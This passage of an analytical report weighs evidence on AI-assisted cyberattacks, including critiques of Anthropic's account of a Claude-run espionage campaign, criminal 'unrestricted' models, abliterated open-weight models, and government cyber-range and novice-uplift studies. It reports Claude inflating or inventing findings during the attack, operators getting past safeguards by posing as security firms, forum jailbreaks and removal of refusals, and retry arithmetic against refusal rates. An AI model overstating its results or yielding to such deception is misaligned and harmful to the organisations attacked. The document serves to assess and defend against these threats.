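Many early critics focused on the lack of indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. A security consultant who goes by Kostas T, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

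Anthropic shared indicators privately with its partners, but everyone else has nothing to search for. CyberScoop's article doesn't name the partners, so outsiders can't ask them whether the indicators matched anything in their records.

Beaumont suspected a worse motive. In a post that BleepingComputer quoted, he wrote that the complete lack of indicators "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out". He also thought the operational impact was probably zero, because existing defences would mostly detect the open-source tools. That slightly weakens his complaint about the missing indicators, since publishing the fingerprints of tools that defenders can already detect would not have protected many people. The network addresses would still have been useful, because companies could have checked whether the same attackers had visited them, and other researchers could have tested the link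 to China.

Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples, failures and "friction points". Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of this, because the prompts that deceived Claude might help the next attacker deceive it. But it could publish counts of how often Claude invented results and how often operators stepped in across the whole campaign, and neither would teach anyone how to attack. Those counts would do more than indicators to settle the argument over the 80 to 90% figure.

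### Was the attack new, and was it autonomous?

"The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," Beaumont said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). According to the article, many researchers compare AI with Metasploit and SEToolkit, two long-established hacking tools. Those tools were useful but did not make attackers much more capable or their attacks much more severe.

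Anthropic agrees with Beaumont about the tools, and wrote that the group's own development work focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". They disagree about whether the integration matters.

In *Sovereign by necessity*, the University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept Anthropic's account and report the view of independent analysts that the novelty "lay in orchestration and volume". The comparison with Metasploit supports them more than it supports the critics. A person using Metasploit has to choose each attack and decide what to do with the result, while in Anthropic's account Claude did much of the choosing.

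Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude could have done this. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Claude could have done 90% of the work and done a lot of it badly, which is consistent with its false findings and with the fact that most of the intrusions failed.

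Others had also used AI models for similar work by then. CyberScoop cites researchers at New York University who, earlier in 2025, used a publicly available version of ChatGPT in a comparable framework to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. An AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped the rankings on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

Later tests make the account easier to believe. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how well public models could carry out a simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. In July 2026, British and American government testers reported that the strongest closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, got all the way through a 32-step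 simulated corporate network in six or seven out of ten attempts.

These results support Anthropic's account only indirectly. The testers used newer models than the September attackers had, and simulated networks may be easier targets than real ones. But human operators could correct the attackers' framework at several points, so it didn't need to get through a network alone. Later attacks by real groups, including one that Unit 42 investigated itself, also make the account more plausible.

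The critics have a better case against the word "autonomous". In its summary, Anthropic described the attack as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checks Claude's output or sends it back to work, not including the people who built the framework. Klein himself said the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who accepts that hackers can now hand large parts of their work to AI, said in The Star that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

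Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was, given that so few of the attacks succeeded, and asked whether a more traditional approach would have worked better. Nobody outside the group can answer that without knowing how often comparable human teams break into similar targets. A low success rate may be acceptable if each attempt costs little, but Anthropic has not published the costs.

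### The case for blaming China

Anthropic claims both that the group was Chinese and that the state sponsored it. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The group's office hours and its day off on a Chinese holiday were smaller, circumstantial details. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

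The overlap in infrastructure could support both claims, but how strongly depends on details that Klein did not give. It would be strong evidence if the group used servers that only a known Chinese unit controlled, but weak evidence if the group rented servers from the same hosting company as that unit.

The choice of targets is weaker evidence, since many intelligence services would like access to technology companies and foreign governments. The office hours fit any country in a similar time zone, and an attacker could imitate them, although that would mean giving up whole weekends of work.

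Tiffany Saade, the Cisco researcher who found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, suggested to CyberScoop that Beijing might have wanted to show Washington what its hackers could do. This could explain why the attackers chose an American model, but it is speculation about motive and adds no evidence about who they were.

On 14 November 2025, the day after the disclosure, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. The Star's headline described the claim as "refuted by China", which is too strong because Lin offered no evidence against it. China has repeatedly criticized accusations of this kind, so his statement does little to show who was responsible. His complaint about evidence deserves more attention because Western researchers were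 making much the same one.

In its full report, Anthropic stated as fact that a "Chinese state-sponsored group" had conducted the operation, but in the summary it wrote "we assess with high confidence". Intelligence analysts use that phrase for a judgement that is based on good evidence but could still be wrong.

MITRE ATT&CK uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". In September 2026, Anthropic called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not mention China in that passage. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has become less sure, because the same report also uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

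### A correction and conflicting versions

On 14 November, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The full report, as first published, already gave the rate as "multiple operations per second", so somebody seems to have introduced the error while shortening the text.

Anthropic's argument that no person could have been typing the commands still holds at the corrected speed. But such a large mistake in a prominent claim gave sceptics fair reason to wonder how carefully the company had checked the rest of its account.

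The two texts also differ on how the operators deceived Claude. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for security firms, while in the summary they told Claude that *it* worked for one. Both may have happened, and the basic trick is the same.

The accounts also differ on when the framework was built. In the summary, the operators developed it after choosing their targets, but Klein said that people had built it ahead of time. Klein's version makes more sense for a group attacking about 30 organizations. Building their main tool after picking their victims would make the campaign look more improvised than Anthropic suggests elsewhere.

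These discrepancies make it unwise to base an argument on a single phrase from either text, particularly an argument about how closely people supervised Claude. None of them suggests that the attack didn't happen.

### Anthropic's interest in the story

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using the story to influence regulation. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Regulatory capture means companies bending the rules of their industry to their own advantage. LeCun said the aim was to scare people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

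The September attack suits that purpose poorly, because the attackers used a closed model and got past its safeguards. Anthropic could still argue that it noticed the attack, which might have gone unnoticed if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it pioneered the release of open-weight models.

LeCun also reposted an analysis by someone who had asked Claude whether Anthropic's report contained evidence for its claims. Claude can check the report for missing evidence, but it has no memory of the attackers' sessions, so its answer couldn't show whether the attack took place.

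The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "marketing guff", and it does contain some marketing. Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and it advised security teams to experiment with AI. The account also flatters the product, because it describes spies choosing Claude and using it to do the work of a whole team.

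But Anthropic also had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards by deception and used its product to break into government agencies, and that Claude had made things up. If the company had invented the attack, it would have had to deceive the authorities, the supposed victims and the other AI developers with which it shared indicators. Its commercial interest better explains words such as "unprecedented" and "fundamental shift" than it explains the whole story.

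Woodward and Rogoyski believe the account and treat the attack as a real change in how criminals and states can use AI. But they distrust the way AI companies talk about danger, describing some of the industry's warnings about its own models as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" and connecting them with the companies' need to raise enormous sums for training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* takes the announcement more straightforwardly as a warning that AI is advancing faster than people expect.

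### How researchers grade the evidence

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) grades reports of cyber incidents by the strength of the evidence that the attacker used a language model. The top grade, "directly observed", means that an AI company's own records showed the use or that malware in real attacks contacted a model. "Likely" means that a company inferred the use from traces such as the style of the code. The paper leaves a case unmarked if the use is unconfirmed.

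The account of the September attack got the top grade, as did 17 of the other 26 reports that mention language models. Microsoft's account of a North Korean group writing malware with AI coding tools got only "likely", because Microsoft inferred the AI use. The researchers left Unit 42's November 2025 study of WormGPT and KawaiiGPT ungraded because it describes tools for sale, not an attack.

The top grade is fair for the question that Mehta and colleagues asked, because Anthropic's logs are about the most direct evidence possible of Claude's use. But the researchers did not grade the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% estimate, which their table gives as part of the case description. They also accepted an AI company's records without requiring independent confirmation, and all five Anthropic cases in the catalogue got the top grade. The September attack would rank lower under a scheme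 that required such confirmation.

Much of the wider literature relies on the same kind of source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks and attributes it to "security analyses by AI companies". Over 100 experts contributed to that report, but their agreement doesn't make a company's private logs available for others to check.

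The figures in Unit 42's January 2026 analysis came from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm the account. Unit 42 could have observed the attack itself if a victim had hired it or if its parent company's products had recorded the intrusion, but repeating Anthropic's figures is not evidence that either happened. The analysis does add an expert opinion, since Unit 42's staff investigate hundreds of intrusions a year and found the account credible enough to use as their example.

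## What are unrestricted models, and what do they give criminals?

The September 2025 attackers used Claude, so the evidence on unrestricted models comes from other sources, mainly researchers who read criminal forums, tested the tools sold there or counted altered models in public libraries. Most of it suggests that unrestricted models are easy to get, but that those sold to criminals are mediocre.

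### Four ways to get a model that helps with crime

A criminal can download an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses.

Sellers often claim to have a model trained for crime, meaning one trained on criminal material such as malicious code and phishing templates. According to Unit 42, the creator of the original WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023, claimed to have trained it on confidential data about malware. The creator reportedly started from GPT-J 6B, a small existing open-source model.

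Some paid services operate under a criminal brand but pass their customers' requests to a mainstream AI company's model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined tools sold under the WormGPT name and, as CyberScoop reported, traced several to models from Mistral AI and to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, Cato's researchers say that these versions were adapted from existing models.

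A person can also mislead a mainstream model directly, as the September attackers did. This is usually called jailbreaking.

| Route | Who can read the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Altered open-weight model on the user's own machine | Only the user | Nobody |
| Model trained for crime, on the seller's servers | The seller | The seller |
| Paid service that uses a mainstream model | The seller and the AI company | The seller and the AI company |
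| Mainstream model misled by its user | The AI company | The AI company |

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, uses only three categories and groups all models designed by criminals together. Resold services are worth separating from the rest because they can stop working as soon as the AI company notices them. Buyers often can't tell which kind they have paid for.

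### What Unit 42 tested in November 2025

Unit 42 defined malicious models as ones built or adapted for attack, whose makers removed the safety filters during training. It isn't clear that either of its two examples fits this definition. The developers of WormGPT 4 would neither confirm nor deny that they had altered a model, and they may only have found a lasting way to jailbreak someone else's.

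KawaiiGPT's creator claimed to have a custom-built model, and Unit 42 left open whether this was true. The researchers often set up the program in less than five minutes, which suggests that it sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, though a very small model could also download in that time. The creator's weekly report to users also suggests this, because it mentioned running costs and work involving Grok and Claude.

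Sellers began advertising WormGPT 4 around 27 September 2025. It cost $50 for a month, $175 for a year or $220 for permanent access, and buyers could also get the source code. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. KawaiiGPT was free. Its creator reported more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week, and its Telegram channel had 180 members in early November. These are small audiences for tools that Unit 42 called "a new baseline for digital risk". Some of the members were probably researchers, journalists or people who were just curious.

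The researchers asked WormGPT 4 for a program to encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer, which is the central step in a ransomware attack. It returned a script that they described as functional. It also wrote a ransom note that gave the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled. They asked KawaiiGPT for a phishing email from an invented bank, a script for moving from one computer to another, a script for copying emails off a victim's machine, and a ransom note. It produced all four.

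The tools produced better phishing messages than code. Unit 42 thought the messages looked professional and could pass as the work of a real chief executive or supplier. It called scripts from both tools "rudimentary", and said that KawaiiGPT's script for lateral movement automated a standard step but added little that was new.

That script logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a working password. The ransomware script is useless until the attacker has access to the victim's computer. Unit 42 unintentionally made the same point when it wrote that KawaiiGPT let a criminal "focus solely on breaching the target system". In the September attack, Claude spent hours on that part of the work.

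Unit 42 concluded that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs", but it described no attack in which anyone had used WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT, and no attempt to run their scripts against a defended network. The advertisements and subscriber counts show that some people wanted these tools. Unit 42 also said that such models had "fundamentally removed some of the barriers" of technical skill. That is close to the January claim and hard to test, because Unit 42 didn't specify how many barriers or which ones. The tests do show that a person who can't write a convincing English email or a simple script can now get both for $50 or less.

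### Subscriptions, resellers and fakes

New brands have kept appearing since then. In June 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon had described a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. In August, another security company, Trellix, drew attention to MessiahGPT. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes what its sellers promised, and *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Russian for "ChatGPT for bad guys"; Antipov, 2026) gives the price as $8 a month, but neither the low price nor the long list of features is evidence that the tool works.

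*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the security company Sophos tried out Luciferus, one of the new services, which a seller advertised on a Russian-language criminal forum in August 2026. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The forum advertisement offered plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed different plans at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

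Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. Luciferus replied with an explanation in Russian, followed by source code. The researchers did not run the code, so their test does not show whether it works.

Another service was largely fake. Researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied its leaked source code. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) ("Ordinary neural networks sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI' for $60–700"), they found an ordinary open model from Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions. The service summarized public articles about cybersecurity. The sellers had advertised automatic network scanning and the ability to generate viruses that change their own code,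 but neither feature existed. Only about 200 of the more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

The leak is better evidence than an advertisement or a chat with the finished product, because the researchers could see what the service did with a request. However, it covers only one service. Positive Technologies also sells security products, though finding that a feared tool is mostly pretence doesn't obviously help it sell them. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) ("Novice attackers are sold ordinary neural networks as hacking software") puts the usual subscription at $20 to $50 a month. Novices who subscribe may get a worse version of something available free.

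Criminals also sell access to mainstream models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which let a buyer's software use those models through somebody else's account. Other members advertised for specialists in writing instructions for AI. One seller offered a new version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing program that criminals also use, with a connection to Claude. Sophos judged that sellers often used such AI branding for features that added convenience but no new method of attack. It had not checked whether the advertised tools worked.

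### The supply of altered open-weight models

Unrestricted models are available for free. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research company 10a Labs, reports 3,471 altered models published on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users compressed these and republished them as 8,164 further versions, many small enough to run on a home computer.

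Until late 2025, altering a model took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then somebody released a free tool that automated the job, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Automation has sharply reduced the skill needed to remove a model's restrictions, but not the skill needed to break into a company.

These models are also hard to withdraw. One Hugging Face account published 936 compressed versions before it disappeared from the site, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

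The 10a Labs researchers also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an altered model. They classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. People also have non-criminal reasons to want models that don't refuse, such as writing erotic fiction.

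Garcia and colleagues counted published models and programs, not downloads, users or attacks. They classified them with a single pass by GPT-5 and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. They also cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with only 74% of unsafe requests, which suggests that many "unrestricted" models are not fully unrestricted.

Altered models appear much less often in criminal markets than in public libraries. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved such models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build one. People who can download a model for free have little reason to buy it on a forum, so the low count doesn't show that criminals avoid them.

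### What criminals say about quality

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) offers the best evidence on what buyers think. Using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of criminal forums, they gathered 97,895 discussion threads with AI-related terms from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely and later added material up to July 2026.

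They found much excitement about "dark AI" and many requests for free access, but hardly any discussion of the tools proving useful. Users complained that the models couldn't produce working code without a lot of expert help. Fewer than 25 threads discussed WormGPT at any one time, and interest in dark AI products had declined since early 2024. People claiming to have developed one famous product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that jailbreaking ChatGPT gave the same or better results. They complained that the press had made it sound worse than it was.

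*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark web forum Dread, counted 968 mentions of general-purpose models and 109 of criminal brands such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The 968 include 219 uses of "LLM" alone, which could refer to either kind. Without those, general-purpose models still lead by about seven to one. Hughes and colleagues report that Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), who studied more than 160 forum conversations, also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal models.

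Forum posts that mention a tool don't show that anyone uses it, and people who make money with a tool may keep quiet about it. The Cambridge researchers read only forums that anyone can join, so they could have missed closed groups and professional gangs. They argue that useful tools would still have produced a visible trade in guides and add-ons. This argument is reasonable for tools that are for sale, but weaker for a gang that runs its own model and doesn't want to sell it.

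By late 2024, forum users were complaining that jailbreaks worked for only a week or a few days. Some turned to open-weight models that they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these slow, expensive to run and far less capable. From January 2026, more forum users took up Claude, as legitimate programmers did, mostly for ordinary coding. The researchers also saw more fraud by sellers who took money for access to Claude that they didn't have.

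Security vendors describe a somewhat different trend. ReliaQuest reports that forum users increasingly prefer altered open-weight models to the best mainstream ones because the altered models are private and predictable, despite their weaker performance. The two accounts may be about different tasks. A criminal can ask Claude for a website or a program to manage customers, since nothing in the request looks harmful, but may want an altered model for the few requests that Claude would refuse. Cyberoo, an Italian security company, found a dark web discussion in which users combined Claude and Gemini with altered versions of the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5 and Qwen 3.6.

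In a separate analysis, Cisco Talos directly observed at least one attacker make this switch, giving up on a model with restrictions and moving to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Talos concluded that restrictions had accomplished little in its cases, because most attackers got past them by claiming to have permission. Hughes and colleagues concluded that restrictions add useful friction. Both may be right about the people they studied, since Talos was looking at people already engaged in attacks, who presumably had more reason to persist than the average forum member.

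### What this means for Unit 42's claim

The evidence supports the first part of Unit 42's January claim, that people have modified models to remove their restrictions. It also supports the claim about large automated campaigns if those campaigns are only mass phishing, which doesn't take a very good model. This doesn't settle whether novices gain much beyond that.

Unit 42's January 2026 analysis doesn't show that buyers of unrestricted models could run an attack like the one in September 2025. It treats the sale of these models and the misuse of legitimate ones as a single problem. SecurityWeek's *WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT* mentions the September attack, which used Claude, but treats the two problems separately.

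Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything about hacking, so an altered model is roughly as capable as the original. It may also change in ways its users didn't intend. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared ordinary and altered versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on financial bets. The altered versions bet on a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen, and used fewer words that expressed uncertainty when they criticized their own answers. Claude, which hadn't been altered this way, still overstated its findings in the September attack. An altered model that expressed less doubt could give its operators more to check, though the study tested bets and not intrusions.

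An unrestricted model's usefulness to criminals therefore depends heavily on how good the original open-weight model is. Accounts disagree about the gap between open-weight and closed models in late 2026. According to Kommersant, the Positive Technologies and ITMO researchers think that open-weight models achieve results comparable to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. ReliaQuest says they still fall short of the best closed models. The best open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed ones by some months in general ability.

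A gap of that size matters little for phishing but could matter a lot for an agent carrying out a long attack alone, because errors accumulate. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, like the simulated network that British and American government testers used in July 2026, and one failed step ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 72% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 19%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but it can still be large.

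The models that criminals can easily run are also weaker than the best open-weight ones. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the altered models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 120 billion, the size that the seller of Luciferus claimed, takes up about 60 gigabytes at the same compression and needs much more expensive hardware. The strongest open-weight models are larger still. A forum user who finds a small model useless at home therefore learns little about what a well-funded group could do with a large one on rented servers.

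Such a group has better options now than when Unit 42 made its claim. If open-weight models are only some months behind closed ones, the best of them in late 2026 should be at least as capable as the version of Claude the attackers used in September 2025. A group able to build a similar framework could then attempt a similar attack without any AI company reading its requests or closing its accounts. Documented attacks using the open-weight DeepSeek models are better evidence of whether this is possible than anything sold in the forums.

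## Does AI remove the skill barrier?

A capable model is of little use to a would-be criminal who can't get it to break into anything. Unit 42's claim about skill therefore depends on the people using the models as well as on the models. Written out, the argument that AI removes the skill barrier has four premises:

1. Models can carry out the technical steps of an intrusion.
2. People without technical skill can get models to carry them out.
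3. Together, the steps make an attack that works on a real organization.
4. The attacker needs no other skill that is hard to acquire.

If all four are true, a person with no relevant knowledge can do what used to take a specialist. If some are only partly true, AI lowers the barrier but doesn't remove it, and the attacker still needs some knowledge, though less than before. Unit 42 claimed in January only that campaigns take less skill than they once did, which requires less evidence than a claim that AI removes the barrier.

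AI can also make skilled attackers faster, which is easy to confuse with lowering the skill barrier because both lead to more attacks. Suppose AI lets a novice who tries ten targets a month break into one instead of none, and lets an expert who breaks into half of their targets try a hundred a month instead of ten. Only the novice has got past a barrier, but the novice adds one break-in a month while the expert adds 45. Novices would account for most of the extra break-ins only if there were more than 45 of them for every expert.

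### Can models carry out the technical steps?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. The Last Ones, the 32-step range used in the July 2026 tests, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a human expert would need about twenty hours to complete it.

When Unit 42 published its analysis in January 2026, no model had finished this range. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users, became the first to finish it in April. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Other models soon finished the range too, and AISI built harder ones.

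| Range | Reported (2026) | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
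| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI, and the Kimi K3 result from a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

Zero Energy is a much harder test than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network that belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models ran experiments on the network, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools.

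Constantin (2026) reports the 12 successes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Five hours can't be the typical time, though, because Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The range was easier than a real hardened network in some ways. It had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These flaws make the result weaker evidence about well-run companies, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and failed every time.

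An attacker can also get better results by paying for longer attempts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, tested the effect of letting models process more text per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical sophistication to get this gain, so it is available to novices as well as experts.

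Finding unknown flaws in real software is harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges of this kind, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" tier. A spy targeting a particular well-defended agency might need to find unknown flaws, but an extortionist who can pick victims with old, unrepaired ones may never need to.

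So the strongest closed models can now do the technical work of an intrusion, at least when their developers turn off the safeguards. None of these tests included an unskilled attacker, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help one.

### Can unskilled people get models to do it?

Beginners at hacking usually struggle with the tools before they can try out clever ideas. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience through security exercises with an AI agent. They describe complex toolsets and opaque workflows as the usual obstacles. The study can't show how much an agent helps, because it has no one to compare the student with.

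RAND, an American research institute, ran a much larger comparison for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, almost exactly the period between the September attack and Unit 42's analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work on security challenges with or without AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three chains, each imitating an attack from start to finish.

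AI access usually made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gain well, though a gain that large would matter a great deal. If there were 39 novices in each group, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it, the difference would be seven people, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +38 points. Those results would be consistent with AI having no effect or with AI nearly tripling the number of novices who finish.

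AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences weren't significant either. If the pattern is real, chatbots made it easier for novices to get started but left most of the later difficulty in place.

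The models' refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half, or one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

The same RAND researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, instead of human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while people in the earlier trial had worked on the challenges for up to eight hours. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

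The second test used newer models. It also replaced the chatbot with an agent, so nobody had to run the code and interpret the errors by hand, which was where novices were most likely to fail.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on novices. The user was a researcher who knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognize a stalled process. A novice might give up too early, or believe the agent when it wrongly reports success, as Claude sometimes did in the September attack.

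The NeuroGrid hacking contest gives some idea of what people of different ability do with AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams over 72 hours and 36 challenges. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports gains in output of up to 1.4 times overall and 4.1 times for elite teams.

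The lower-ranked teams solved noticeably more challenges with AI, so it is not quite right to say that AI hinders them. But they were also 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to the press release from the organizer, Hack The Box, on Tech Show Frankfurt's site. Among the best teams, AI mainly added speed. The contest is evidence that AI both lowers the skill barrier and makes experts faster, and the effect on experts looks larger.

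The hacking contest is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or motivated from the start. Even the lowest-ranked team probably knew more than the novices in RAND's trial.

A novice also has to deal with refusals. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, but most criminals can't get OpenAI to disable them. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

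An attacker who wants no refusals can use an open-weight model and accept lower performance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking in the July tests, and it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, so a novice would have to rent access. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months in AISI's internal cyber evaluations. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

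### Do the steps add up to a working attack?

In AISI's earlier ranges, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut them out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

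*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) added an AI defender, which faced an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 in 20 experiments on two simulated networks. The defender started 30 minutes early so it could change passwords and close off weak spots, then watched for intruders and responded. Each session lasted about six hours.

The attackers compromised the enterprise network in all ten experiments run on it, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time, but they never succeeded on the military network. Neither the choice of defending model nor the hacking group the attacker imitated changed whether the attack succeeded.

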